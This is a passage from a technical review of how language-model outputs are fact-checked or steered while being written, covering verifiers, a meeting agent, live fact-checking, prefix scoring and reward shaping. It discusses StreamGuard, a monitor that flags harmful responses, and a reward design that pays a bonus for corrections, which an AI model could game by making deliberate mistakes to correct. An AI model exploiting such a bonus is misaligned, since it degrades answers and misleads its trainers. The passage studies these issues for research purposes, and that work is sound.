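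But those times come from a version with Llama 3.1 8B as the refiner, which raised Llama's score only from 23.7 to 24.3 without passages and lowered it from 31.7 to 31.1 with them. The accuracy gains in the table required GPT-4o as the refiner.

The experiments also only simulated streaming. The researchers split finished answers into sentences, so the answering model never continued from a corrected sentence. The scores therefore don't measure whether early correction stops it from making further errors. On the Curie answer, this procedure could produce "Her 1911 prize was for chemistry. Correction: it was for chemistry", because it would fix the first sentence but leave the answer's own correction in place.

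The verifier does not run a search, so its verdicts come from what it learned in training. Its accuracy ranged from 82% to 93%, depending on the model and dataset, on test sentences, half of which were true and half altered by GPT-4o. Any false sentence in its training examples came last, so none of the examples included an error followed by a retraction.

### Pausing to search

*Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Ewe, a system from Meta that looks for evidence while a model is still writing. The model pauses at regular intervals, and if it has completed a new sentence, Ewe extracts the claims and checks them against Google search results. If any claim fails, Ewe deletes the sentence, gives the model the evidence and lets it try again.

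The evidence goes into a memory outside the text. The model processes each group of passages separately and stores the results, so the system can replace one group without reprocessing the rest. At each layer, the model combines its current text with each of the k groups in turn, and once with none. This gives k + 1 lists of activations hᵢ, which it averages with weights αᵢ that depend on how relevant its attention mechanism finds each group:

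h = Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ / Σᵢ αᵢ

When the memory is full, new evidence replaces the oldest.

The researchers tested Ewe on 813 prompts from four collections that ask for long factual answers. They scored the answers with VeriScore, an F1 score that rewards an answer both for the share of its claims that a search supports and for containing enough supported claims. The table gives the scores for Llama 3.1 70B. "Passages first" means the model received ten relevant passages before it started and nothing afterwards.

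| Prompts | Model alone | Passages first | Ewe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 64.3 | 72.7 | 75.9 |
| Fava | 52.0 | 56.8 | 61.0 |
| AlpacaFact | 63.8 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Biography | 37.1 | 43.8 | 49.7 |

On average, Ewe scored 9.1 points higher than the model alone. Giving the model passages only at the start would have added 5.5 of those points, so checking and searching during the answer added about 3.6. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, checking and searching added only 1.3. The researchers suggest that a smaller model is worse at using the feedback and may write another false sentence.

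Ewe's VeriScore results could be inflated because its internal checker uses the same claim-extraction and verification models as VeriScore. To test this, six people judged sentences from Ewe and from the model that was given passages first. Their agreement with VeriScore, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 for Ewe and 0.61 for the other system. This suggests that Ewe was not just exploiting the metric's mistakes, but the comparison used only 95 judgments.

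In a smaller test on 50 LongFact prompts, most of the improvement came from supplying evidence rather than from rejecting sentences. The score was 72.5 with passages first, 73.0 when the system also made the model rewrite false sentences without telling it why, and 74.8 when the system supplied evidence as well.

Telling the model which claims to avoid sometimes led it to repeat a false claim and then add a note that the claim was not factual. Such an answer passes the final-text standard but fails the every-statement standard.

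Chen and colleagues give no times in seconds, saying only that Ewe is not much slower than other systems that search repeatedly while they write. Checking more often improved scores but required more searches. Checking only when the model seemed uncertain, as measured by the entropy of its tokens or the probability of its least likely token, could do better than a fixed schedule while using fewer checks.

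Ewe deletes sentences, so a reader watching the text appear would see some of them vanish. To avoid this, a chatbot would have to hold back each sentence until it passed the check.

### Giving people time to correct themselves

Streaming-VR and Ewe act as soon as a sentence fails a check. Jarvis, a speech agent that joins online meetings, waits to see whether somebody else will correct the mistake (Oh, Hiraki and colleagues, 2026). It has the document that the group is discussing, and it speaks up when people get a fact from it wrong or can't find one they need.

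Jarvis keeps a list of open errors. Suppose the document is a biography of Marie Curie and someone says her 1911 Nobel Prize was for physics.

1. A language model compares each speaker's turn with the document. It finds the contradiction and records the point in dispute, "field of the 1911 prize", along with the sentence that gives the right answer.
2. The ledger opens an entry for this point with a count of 1. If a later turn repeats the error, the count rises by 1. A turn about something else leaves it unchanged.
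3. On every turn, the self-repair check asks a language model whether anyone has since stated the correct fact. A fixed rule then confirms this. The right answer must appear in the last three turns, with at least 60% of its main words and every number exactly right. A question or "I can't recall" doesn't count.
4. Jarvis speaks if the count reaches 2 and the entry is still open, unless it has recently dealt with the same point.

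If the next speaker says "So both of her prizes were for physics", the count reaches 2 and Jarvis corrects the group. If they instead say "No, the 1911 one was for chemistry", the entry closes and Jarvis stays silent.

To test Jarvis, the researchers used a language model to generate conversations about 180 research papers. They planted 720 false claims that the speakers accepted and 720 that the speakers corrected two turns later. Jarvis stayed silent after 96.8% of the corrected claims and intervened on 76.9% of the uncorrected ones. When it intervened on a false claim, what it said was at least partly correct 95.3% of the time.

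Of the 166 uncorrected errors that Jarvis missed, 117 were facts borrowed from a different paper. To catch a borrowed fact, Jarvis must detect that the document doesn't contain it, whereas a changed number contradicts a particular sentence. Forty-four misses, some of which may be among those 117, happened because Jarvis waited for the problem to recur and never returned to it.

These misses point to a weakness in using the ledger for written answers. The count rises only when someone repeats the error, and a chatbot often states a fact only once, so an entry for "physics" could stay at 1 until the end of the answer. A checker for written text would instead need to count the sentences since the error.

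Waiting still helped in this test. When Oh and colleagues removed both the waiting rule and the self-repair check, Jarvis stayed silent on only 16% of the errors that speakers later corrected, and it spoke before the correction in 80% of cases. But the planted conversations may have made waiting unusually easy. In the uncorrected cases, the other speaker took up the false claim over the next two turns, which raised the count, while in the corrected cases the other speaker gave a short reply before the first speaker fixed the mistake.

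The researchers then tested Jarvis with 23 people in 14 Zoom sessions, each about one of two research papers. A leader made false statements from a prepared list, and the participants made mistakes of their own.

| Kind of error | Total | Jarvis intervened | A participant corrected it first | Nobody corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 84 | 52 | 10 | 22 |
| Spontaneous | 32 | 19 | 4 | 9 |

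Jarvis therefore acted on about three in five errors of either kind. Including answers to open questions, it decided to intervene 164 times, and it made 85% of these decisions within two turns of the problem. Its planned response matched the paper in 148 cases, was partly right in 15, for example because a value was wrong or missing, and was wrong in one.

In parts of the sessions, Jarvis raised a virtual hand and waited for permission to speak. Ten participants preferred this, five preferred that it speak directly, and eight said it depended. The median wait for permission was 6.5 seconds, but one in ten waits exceeded 50 seconds. Ten times, a participant stated the right fact before Jarvis could give its correction, nearly always while its hand was up. The researchers also tried counts of 1 and 3 instead of 2, but participants' ratings showed no clear preference.

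### Live fact-checking of political speech

Journalists have tried for years to check speeches and debates live, and their experience shows how much this depends on having the evidence ready. Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation* describes how the British charity live-checked nine debates and other television events during the 2024 election campaign, publishing more than 20 posts during one debate. For the US president's State of the Union address in February 2026, PolitiFact (2026) drew on 1,144 earlier checks of Donald Trump's statements. But live checks don't always reach the audience in time. ABC News' *Fact checks were prevalent during and after the Biden-Trump debate* reports that there were thorough checks of the June 2024 debate, but none were available to television viewers as they watched.

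Squash, a Duke University project, tried to display fact-checks on screen automatically as politicians spoke. It converted speech to text, picked out factual claims and searched a database of published fact-checks for a match. Adair (2021), in *The lessons of Squash, our groundbreaking automated fact-checking platform*, reports that a summary could appear seconds after a politician spoke. But during one news conference, Squash found only two matches in more than an hour, because fact-checkers had not yet covered most of the claims.

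Every step of the process also introduced errors. The transcription turned a "powerful storm that swept through Iowa" into "Armpit sweat". The matching software linked a remark about the moon landings to an article about road permits because both contained the word "years". Even when the match was right, the summary stayed on screen for 15 seconds. The candidates might make two more claims in that time, and viewers then couldn't tell which claim was false.

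Later systems search the web, so they can check claims that nobody has checked before. *LiveFC* (V and Setty, 2024) describes a system that transcribes a debate, identifies the speaker and rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense on its own. The system then turns each checkable claim into questions, searches for answers and takes a majority vote over the evidence, all within seconds.

In the June 2024 debate, the system judged 691 claims and disputed 375 of them. The debate lasted about 90 minutes, so the system disputed a claim every 14 seconds on average. If each warning had stayed on screen for 15 seconds, as Squash's summaries did, the warnings would have been almost continuous.

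The system found all 30 claims that PolitiFact had checked. Its macro F1 was 0.84 against PolitiFact's verdicts and 0.71 on the developers' own test data. Neither figure measures how many of the other 661 verdicts were right. V and Setty acknowledge that some of the claims were false positives, which they later removed.

New claims are harder to check because the evidence about them is sparse and still changing, as Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026) warn in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*. They describe a system that reached a macro F1 of 0.81 on standard benchmarks. They also compared it with seven professional fact-checkers, hired for the study, on 174 claims less than a day old. They treat hours as the realistic time limit for checking such claims.

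Newer models may remove some of these obstacles. GDELT Project's *Legislative Experiments With Gemini* describes using Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract and check the claims in the 2026 State of the Union address. But the model was given the complete transcript, and the project described real-time checking as something for the future.

Chatbot answers avoid several of these problems. They need no transcription, they have only one speaker, and much of what they cover is old enough to have reliable sources. An answer about Marie Curie's prizes is much easier to check than a claim about this morning's news.

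### How long to wait

A checker that finds a false claim can flag it immediately or wait to see whether the writer corrects it. Waiting avoids some needless flags, but readers see uncorrected claims without a flag for longer.

Suppose a model makes 100 false claims. It corrects 20 of them one sentence later, four two sentences later and one three sentences later, and never corrects the other 75. The 25 corrections are close to the 26% that Llama 3.1 8B retracted on Yang and Jia's birthplace questions, but the timing is invented. Suppose also that the checker recognises every error and every correction. The last column shows the total number of sentences for which the claims stand before they are flagged or corrected.

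| Sentences waited | Flags | Flags on claims the model would have corrected | Total time uncorrected, in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 76 | 1 | 180 |
| 3 | 75 | 0 | 256 |

Waiting one sentence before flagging claims avoids 20 needless flags but leaves 100 claims unflagged for that sentence, or five for each flag avoided. Waiting for a second sentence avoids only four more needless flags and leaves 20 claims unflagged for each one avoided. Waiting for a third avoids one more and leaves 76 claims unflagged.

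More generally, let A be the harm of a needless flag and B the harm of leaving a false claim uncorrected for one more sentence. Let h be the probability that a claim still standing will be corrected in the next sentence. It is worth waiting another sentence if

h × A > B

In the example, h is 0.20 at first, then 0.05, then about 0.013. If a needless flag is ten times as harmful as one more sentence of exposure, the checker should wait one sentence and then act. If a program copies each sentence into a database, B may be so large that the checker shouldn't wait at all.

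The Jarvis results allow a similar calculation for errors that the checker misses altogether by waiting. Patience raised the share of self-corrected errors on which Jarvis stayed silent by about 81 percentage points. It also caused Jarvis to miss 44 of 720 uncorrected errors, or 6.1%, assuming that it would otherwise have caught them. If speakers correct a share r of their errors, and a missed error is as bad as a needless interruption, patience pays when

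0.81 × r > 0.061 × (1 − r)

This holds when r is above about 7%. Half of the errors in the planted conversations were self-corrected, far above that level. In the live sessions, participants corrected 14 of 116 errors (12%) before Jarvis did. In Yang and Jia's tests, the smaller models retracted between 1.5% and 26% of their wrong answers, so the same wait would help with some models and hurt with others. If a missed error is worse than an interruption, the required share is higher.

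Unlike a meeting, a chatbot can also hold text back while the checker waits, so that no reader sees a false claim. The larger models that Oh and colleagues tested wrote 84 to 101 tokens per second, so a 25-token sentence would take about 0.3 seconds. Holding back two sentences would therefore take little time, and most of the delay would come from searching for evidence. If the correction arrived in time, the system could remove both the error and the correction, and the answer the reader saw would meet the every-statement standard.

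Live transcription systems can compromise between showing text early and getting it right. *WhisperKit* (2025) describes systems that show provisional words immediately and later replace them with confirmed words, which they can't change. A fact-checker could likewise put a provisional mark on "physics" and confirm or remove it after the next sentence. But frequent changes are distracting. One service compared with WhisperKit tied it for the shortest delay but revised its provisional words so often that WhisperKit's developers judged it undesirable for live use.

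## What score should an incomplete statement receive?

A fact-checker can wait for the next sentence before it flags "physics", but a system that steers the writing has to score each candidate word before the model writes it. When the Curie answer has reached "Her 1911 prize was for", such a system scores the text with "physics" added and with "chemistry" added, then makes the higher-scoring word more likely. It therefore needs a way to score text that later words might still correct.

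### How a score changes the next word

Value-guided decoding leaves the language model itself alone and adjusts its probabilities at each step. Let u be the prefix so far, w a candidate for the next token, P(w | u) the model's own probability for it, and s(uw) the score of the longer prefix. The adjusted probability is

P′(w | u) = P(w | u) × exp(β × s(uw)) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerators for all the candidates, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β sets the strength of the steering. At β = 0 the scores have no effect, and as β grows, nearly all the probability shifts to the highest-scoring candidate. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score multiplies each numerator and Z by the same factor, which cancels.

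In *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, Deng and Raffel (2023) used this formula to make text less toxic and to control whether it sounded positive or negative. They scored only the k most likely candidates at each step. Steering a 65-billion-parameter language model with a small scoring model added about 3% to the computation needed to generate text.

Suppose the next piece of the Curie answer is either "physics." or "chemistry.", with the full stop included to complete the claim. The model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their scores are 0.20 and 0.95, and β is 5. The formula then multiplies the first probability by about 2.7 and the second by about 116, so the chance of "physics." falls from 60% to 3%.

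### Reward and value

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Gao and Wang, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of score. A reward rates the steps already written, while a value estimates how the finished answer will turn out.

A reward for correct steps and a value can differ in either direction. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24. With 8, 3, 1 and 1, the step "8 + 3 = 11" is correct arithmetic and deserves full reward, but its value is zero because nobody can make 24 from 11, 1 and 1. Conversely, the step "Her 1911 prize was for physics." is wrong, but its value under the final-text standard is above zero because the model may still correct it. Of the three questions about an unfinished answer, the reward concerns whether a claim already made is false, and the value concerns whether the finished answer will be truthful.

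If r(uv) is the score of the finished answer made of the prefix u and the continuation v, the value of the prefix is

V(u) = E[r(uv)]

where E is the average over continuations, each weighted by how likely the continuing model is to write it. When r is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, V(u) is the probability that the answer ends well. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) uses this definition for safe endings, and defines a separate value for each model that might do the continuing. *KARL* (2026) describes a search method in which a model with 4 billion parameters predicts this probability for each partial output, and the search keeps the branch with the highest prediction.

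Yu, Gao and Wang argue that steering should use values, since the aim is a correct final answer. In the Game of 24, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 11% of the problems when it always took the most likely token, and 78.7% when a value model chose among 20 candidates at each step. A majority vote over 100 complete attempts reached only 11.7%, so most of the gain came from choosing early steps well rather than from making more attempts.

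### Why a reward model for complete texts is not enough

The obvious shortcut is to take an existing reward model and apply it to prefixes. Reward models usually learn from pairs of complete texts in which people preferred one to the other. If y⁺ is the preferred text and y⁻ the other, the training penalty for a pair is

−ln σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))

where σ turns the difference into a probability. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, proved that a model trained in this way may give any score at all to a prefix.

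The proof treats a text's score as a running total to which each token adds some amount. The penalty depends only on the totals for complete texts, so training does not constrain how a total builds up. Suppose a three-token answer should total 1. The tokens could add 0, 0 and 1, giving running totals of 0, 0 and 1. They could also add 5, −3 and −1, giving 5, 2 and 1, and the penalty would be the same. If every answer followed the first pattern, all unfinished prefixes would score 0, and the steering would do nothing until the last token.

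The theorem describes what training permits, and a real network may behave better. It has to generalise from complete texts to prefixes, and it may well treat a prefix as a short complete answer. Its score would then indicate whether the text would be good if it stopped there. That is a poor guide for "Marie Curie is the only person to have won two Nobel Prizes", which is false if it ends there but true if it continues "in different sciences".

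Rashid and colleagues tested a full-text reward model on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at each of three lengths and left ten complete. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair, and the researchers compared these choices with the model's ranking, excluding ties.

| Share of each summary shown | Agreement between the model and people |
|---|---|
| 25% | 50% |
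| 50% | 43% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 100% | 80% |

The model's ranking of partial summaries matched people's no better than chance, which would be 50%. But there were at most ten pairs at each length. People also find fragments hard to compare, so some of the disagreement may come from their rankings.

Steering experiments by Rashid and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on full texts gives useful scores to prefixes in practice, though much less useful than those from a model trained on prefixes. They steered a model that summarised Reddit posts, and a separate reward model graded 100 of the finished summaries. The average grade was −0.11 without steering. It rose to 1.57 with ARGS, an earlier method that scores prefixes with a full-text reward model, and to 2.36 with a reward model they trained on prefixes.

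The advantage of training on prefixes was smaller elsewhere. In a dialogue task, the three grades were −1.42, −0.97 and −0.88, and the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. In English-to-German translation, ARGS lowered a standard measure of quality from 31.7 to 29.4 while the prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2, but each figure had a margin of error of about 3.5. The grades in the first two tasks measure what people prefer, and people may prefer a false answer.

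### Copying the label of the finished text

Training on prefixes requires labels for prefixes. Rashid and colleagues copied them from the complete texts, so if people preferred one summary to another, the first ten tokens of the preferred summary were also labeled as better than the first ten of the other. Deng and Raffel did the same with numerical labels. Every prefix of a comment with a toxicity of 0.8 had a target of 0.8, and later prefixes were given more weight.

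Copying an answer's final label to each prefix seems unfair to individual prefixes, because the same words can get different labels. "Her 1911 prize was for physics." is labeled 1 in an answer that later corrects itself and 0 in one that doesn't. A model trained on both labels, like the probes for invented details, must give the prefix a single score. If 20% of the training answers with this prefix correct the error and end well, that score is 0.2. Yu, Gao and Wang prove that, in general, a model trained to predict the final label from each prefix learns the probability of a correct ending, so copied labels produce a value even though nobody has estimated one directly.

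The result assumes that each prefix occurs many times in the training data. Long prefixes usually occur once, so the model gets a single label of 0 or 1 for each and has to estimate the score from similar prefixes. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) criticises copied labels for this reason. Its alternative requires only that the predictions for all of a text's prefixes, taken together, match the text's reward, so predictions for individual prefixes can differ.

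Copied labels also depend on which texts are in the collection. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, give a counterexample to their own earlier method. In it, the best answer, A, has the same opening as two poor answers, C and D, while B has a different opening. In the data's three comparisons, people preferred A to B, B to C, and B to D. B's opening therefore wins two comparisons out of three and gets the higher score, although only the other opening can lead to the best answer.

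### Averaging over sampled continuations

Another way to find the value of a prefix is to have a model finish the text many times, score each finished version and average the scores. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) defines a prefix's value as the expected reward when the original, unsteered model continues it.

StreamGuard, a monitor for harmful responses, learns from averages of this kind. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, built its training data in three steps:

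1. Cut a response at some point and have four models, two from the Llama family and two from the Qwen family, write four continuations each.
2. Have an existing safety model score each of the 16 completed responses for harmfulness, from 0 to 1.
3. Use the average of the 16 scores as the target for that prefix.

StreamGuard then learns to predict the target from the prefix alone, so it doesn't have to write continuations while monitoring a live response. In one example from the paper, a response that has reached "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but its target is high because most continuations would supply some. A response that has only reached "The" gets a low target even if the original response went on to be harmful, whereas copying the final label would have marked it as harmful.

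Sixteen samples give only a rough average. If a fifth of all continuations are harmful, the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 16), or 0.1, so targets between 0.1 and 0.3 would be common. With a single continuation, the target would be either 0 or 1.

Kavumba and colleagues also tried replacing the average with the highest or lowest of the 16 scores. They tested the monitors on 813 harmful responses and counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of the sentence that people had marked as the start of the harm. They measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless responses that resemble harmful ones.

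| Target for each prefix | Alarm on time | No alarm | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the continuations | 92.6% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Most harmful continuation | 95.1% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Least harmful continuation | 82.5% | 8.6% | 4.1% |

Scoring an incomplete statement by its most harmful continuation makes the monitor quick but prone to false alarms, while using the least harmful one makes it slow. A rival monitor of the same size, trained to recognise when a response has already become harmful, raised the alarm on time in 89.9% of cases. StreamGuard did only modestly better, perhaps because the harm began in the first sentence of 91% of the test responses, which left little time for a forecast.

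Which model wrote the continuations mattered about as much as whether the score was an average or an extreme. The trained monitor was on time in 93.8% of cases when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and in 85.9% when Qwen2.5 7B did. This may be because a model that often breaks off and refuses makes dangerous openings look safe. Kavumba and colleagues warn against choosing such models.

The value of a prefix therefore depends on both the prefix and whoever continues it. At the retraction rates in Yang and Jia's test, a wrong answer about a birthplace would have a value of 0.26 under the final-text standard if a small Llama model continued it and 0.53 if a larger one did, assuming the continuations contained no other errors. A score computed from one model's continuations can be badly wrong when used to steer another model.

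### Taking the best continuation

In their 2025 paper, Rashid and colleagues object to this dependence. Steering is meant to improve on the original model, so they think a prefix shouldn't lose points because the original model tends to continue it badly. In their example, the model continues one prefix to an answer worth 6 half the time and to one worth −6 the other half, and it always continues a second prefix to an answer worth 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so averaging favours the second prefix, although the best answer starts with the first.

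Their alternative gives each prefix the score of its best possible continuation. Searching every continuation would take far too long, but the rule also has a form that looks only one token ahead:

V(u) = highest V(uw) over all next tokens w

If this equation holds at every step, each prefix of the best complete answer has the same score as the complete answer. Training alternates between comparing complete texts and penalising the squared difference between the equation's two sides. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, a prefix of the best answer never scores below any other prefix.

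They also redesigned the reward model to score every possible next token in one pass, where earlier methods needed a separate pass for each candidate. The results on 100 Reddit summaries were as follows.

| Method | Average grade | Time for 100 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.98 | 2 minutes |
| Average over the original model's continuations | 1.15 | 29 minutes |
| Full-text reward model applied to prefixes | 1.46 | 32 minutes |
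| Labels copied to prefixes | 1.56 | 31 minutes |
| Best continuation | 2.05 | 5 minutes |

The time saved comes from the new design. The higher grade may come from the new rule, the new design or both, because no experiment changes one without the other. On 50 dialogues, the best-continuation method again had a higher grade than the other three steering methods in the table, but its lead over copied labels (1.80 against 1.63) was within the margin of error.

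There is less reason to score a statement by its best continuation if the system can't find that continuation. In the example with two openings, a system that chose the first one and then let the original model finish would get 0 on average instead of 4. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the average is the optimal score when a search commits to one prefix and returns one completion drawn from it. If the system writes several completions and keeps the best, the right score is between the average and the best. If each completion of "Her 1911 prize was for physics." has a 20% chance of correcting the error, the chance that at least one of ten does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. A score near 1 is then realistic if the system can recognise the good completion.

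Scoring a prefix by its best continuation has another drawback for truthfulness. Under the final-text standard, every prefix can still end well, so every prefix scores 1 and steering by the score has no effect. Under the every-statement standard, the score falls from 1 to 0 at the first false claim, which only repeats the settled verdict of "false". A system can safely discard a prefix whose actual best-case score is 0. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* makes the same point about pruning a search, but warns that learned scores generally don't offer this guarantee.

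### A score between the average and the best case

A further option comes from asking what the steering should achieve over whole answers. A common goal is to raise the average reward without moving too far from the original model, which would damage the writing in other ways. In symbols, the system maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the steered model's probabilities differ from the original's. The solution multiplies the original probability of each complete answer by exp(β × r) and rescales.

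To write that ideal mixture of answers one token at a time, the system needs the total probability of all the answers that begin with uw. Adding them up gives the original probability of w multiplied by the average of exp(β × r) over the continuations of uw. This matches the decoding formula exactly if the score of a prefix is

s(u) = (1/β) × ln E[exp(β × r)]

This score is usually called the soft value. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) and *PITA* (2025) both derive it for partial texts, and *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) derives a score of the same form for a decoder that also adjusts how randomly the model picks tokens. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) explains that the soft value lies between the average and the maximum, and moves from the first toward the second as steering gets stronger.

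Suppose again that 20% of the continuations of "Her 1911 prize was for physics." correct the error and end well, and that 95% of the continuations of "Her 1911 prize was for chemistry." end well. Under the final-text standard, a good ending has r = 1 and a bad one r = 0. At β = 5, the soft value of the false prefix is

(1/5) × ln(0.2 × e⁵ + 0.8 × e⁰) = (1/5) × ln 30.5 ≈ 0.68

It would be 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.92 at β = 20. The next table compares the rules at β = 5, using the same starting probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The last column assumes that the system steers only this choice and the original model generates the rest of the answer.

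| Score used | "… physics." | "… chemistry." | Chance of writing "physics." | Answers that end well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% | 50% |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.95 | 3% | 92% |
| Soft value | 0.68 | 0.99 | 24% | 77% |
| Best case | 1 | 1 | 60% | 50% |

The average does best here because it correctly assumes that nobody will steer the later words. The soft value is more lenient because it assumes that the steering will continue. If it does, 97% of the answers that begin with "physics." will go on to correct it, and about 99% of all answers will end well. Almost a quarter of the answers would then state a falsehood and correct it later. The final-text standard accepts these answers, but a reader who stopped after the first sentence would see only the falsehood.

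Under the every-statement standard, r is 0 for every continuation of "physics." because the false claim is already complete. The average, the best case and the soft value, (1/5) × ln 1, are therefore all 0. If the scores for "chemistry." stay about the same, the chance of writing "physics." falls to about 1% under any of the three rules. So for a prefix with a completed false claim, the choice of standard can matter more than the choice of rule.

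The rules still differ for a prefix that contains no false claim yet. "Her 1911 prize was for" has a best-case score of 1 under either standard. Its average score under the final-text standard is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50, because the unsteered model has a 0.6 probability of writing the wrong field next.

### Penalties that a correction can refund

Scores on prefixes can also serve as rewards in training. A model that learns only from the score of its finished answers gets no indication of which of several hundred tokens caused a bad result. Developers can add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping, but the extra rewards may change what the model learns to do.

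Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. Give every state of the task a number Φ, called its potential. For text, the state is the prefix. When the model extends u to uw, the extra reward is

F = Φ(uw) − Φ(u)

Their general version also discounts later rewards, which is unnecessary for a single answer. The intermediate potentials cancel over a whole answer, so the total for a three-token answer is (Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + (Φ₃ − Φ₂) = Φ₃ − Φ₀. The starting potential Φ₀ depends only on the question, so it is the same for every answer and can't affect which is best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may lead to worse behaviour on the original task.

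A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can lead a model to learn to choose the worse ending. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and one worth 100 with a potential of 10. If the process stops there, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the model learns to choose the ending worth 0. Grześ shows that setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends removes the problem.

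For truthfulness, the potential could be −0.5 for each false claim that has not been retracted. Writing "Her 1911 prize was for physics." then lowers the reward by 0.5, and retracting it adds the 0.5 back. Since the potential has to be zero at the end, finishing the answer also adds back any remaining penalty, and the final score alone determines which answer is best. The table shows the total reward for three answers under several schemes. The final score is 1 if the answer ends with no unretracted false claims and 0 otherwise.

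| Scheme | No error | Error, then correction | Error left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty refunded on retraction and at the end | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty refunded on retraction only | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Penalty never refunded | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| No penalty, but a bonus of 0.5 per correction | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first two schemes give identical totals, but the second gives the model feedback on an error as soon as it occurs. The third increases the penalty for uncorrected errors, which is still consistent with the final-text standard. The fourth introduces the every-statement standard, because every false claim lowers the score even if the model retracts it. It is less strict than the pure form of that standard, under which a correction would earn nothing. Under the fourth scheme, correcting an error still raises the score, so the scheme encourages the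 model both to avoid errors and to correct them.

Refunding penalties also limits the harm from a poor detector. As *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out, the best behaviour stays the same whether or not the potential is accurate. If a probe wrongly flagged "1911", the penalty would be refunded by the end. Without the refund, the same mistake would teach the model to avoid a correct date. But the guarantee covers only what the best behaviour is, not how quickly the model learns it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning by an arbitrary amount, so a model with a limited training budget might never reach that behaviour.

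The value of a prefix is a good choice of potential. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the theorem, Klassen (2016) notes that learning becomes easy when the potential equals the best achievable value, and suggests approximating that value. Even the averages in the Curie example would help. The value before the choice was 0.50, so "physics." would receive an immediate reward of −0.30 and "chemistry." would receive +0.45. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes using a model that predicts an answer's length as a potential in the same way, and recommends keeping the predictor fixed while the language model trains. It contrasts this approach with a direct penalty on length, which changes the goal.

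The last scheme in the table is the dangerous one because it gives a bonus for corrections with no matching penalty for errors. An answer with a corrected mistake scores higher than one that was right all along, and an answer with five corrected mistakes would score 3.5. Klassen recounts a similar failure from 1998, when researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away. The rider went round in circles near the starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

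Limiting the bonus to one per answer would stop the repetition, but making and correcting one deliberate mistake would still raise the score. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses in general can still change which course of action brings the most reward. A potential removes the incentive because each error lowers the score by exactly as much as its correction raises it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that single steps around a loop may still bring a positive reward, but no policy can raise its total by repeating the loop.

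## Does steering by scores on unfinished text make answers more truthful?

Steering by scores on unfinished text makes answers more truthful in most published tests, usually by a few percentage points. The tests grade only finished answers, so they don't measure what a reader sees before the answer ends. Most compare steering with greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most likely next token.

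### Checking three tokens at a time

Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, use a larger language model to check a smaller one as it writes:

1. The small model writes three tokens.
2. For each token, the system divides the larger model's probability by the small model's. It then averages the three ratios, giving slightly more weight to earlier tokens.
3. If the average is above a threshold, the tokens stay.
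4. If not, the system rebuilds the three tokens one by one. It tries the two most likely tokens at each point, keeps the two best-scoring paths, and finally adopts the better one.

Suppose the small model gives "physics" a probability of 0.6 and the larger model gives it 0.1. The ratio of the larger model's probability to the small model's is 0.17, which is low enough to raise suspicion. If the probabilities for "chemistry" are 0.4 and 0.9, its ratio is 2.25.

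The table shows scores with greedy decoding and with monitoring. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and the other three tests contain factual questions.

| Small model (monitor) | TruthfulQA, truthful | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (70B) | 38.2 → 44.1 | 64.8 → 72.1 | 36.6 → 40.5 | 24.2 → 27.5 |
| Llama 3 8B (70B) | 43.6 → 47.1 | 72.4 → 80.8 | 39.6 → 47.4 | 81.4 → 85.2 |
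| Gemma 2 2B (27B) | 45.5 → 54.7 | 54.0 → 64.6 | 23.0 → 31.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 |

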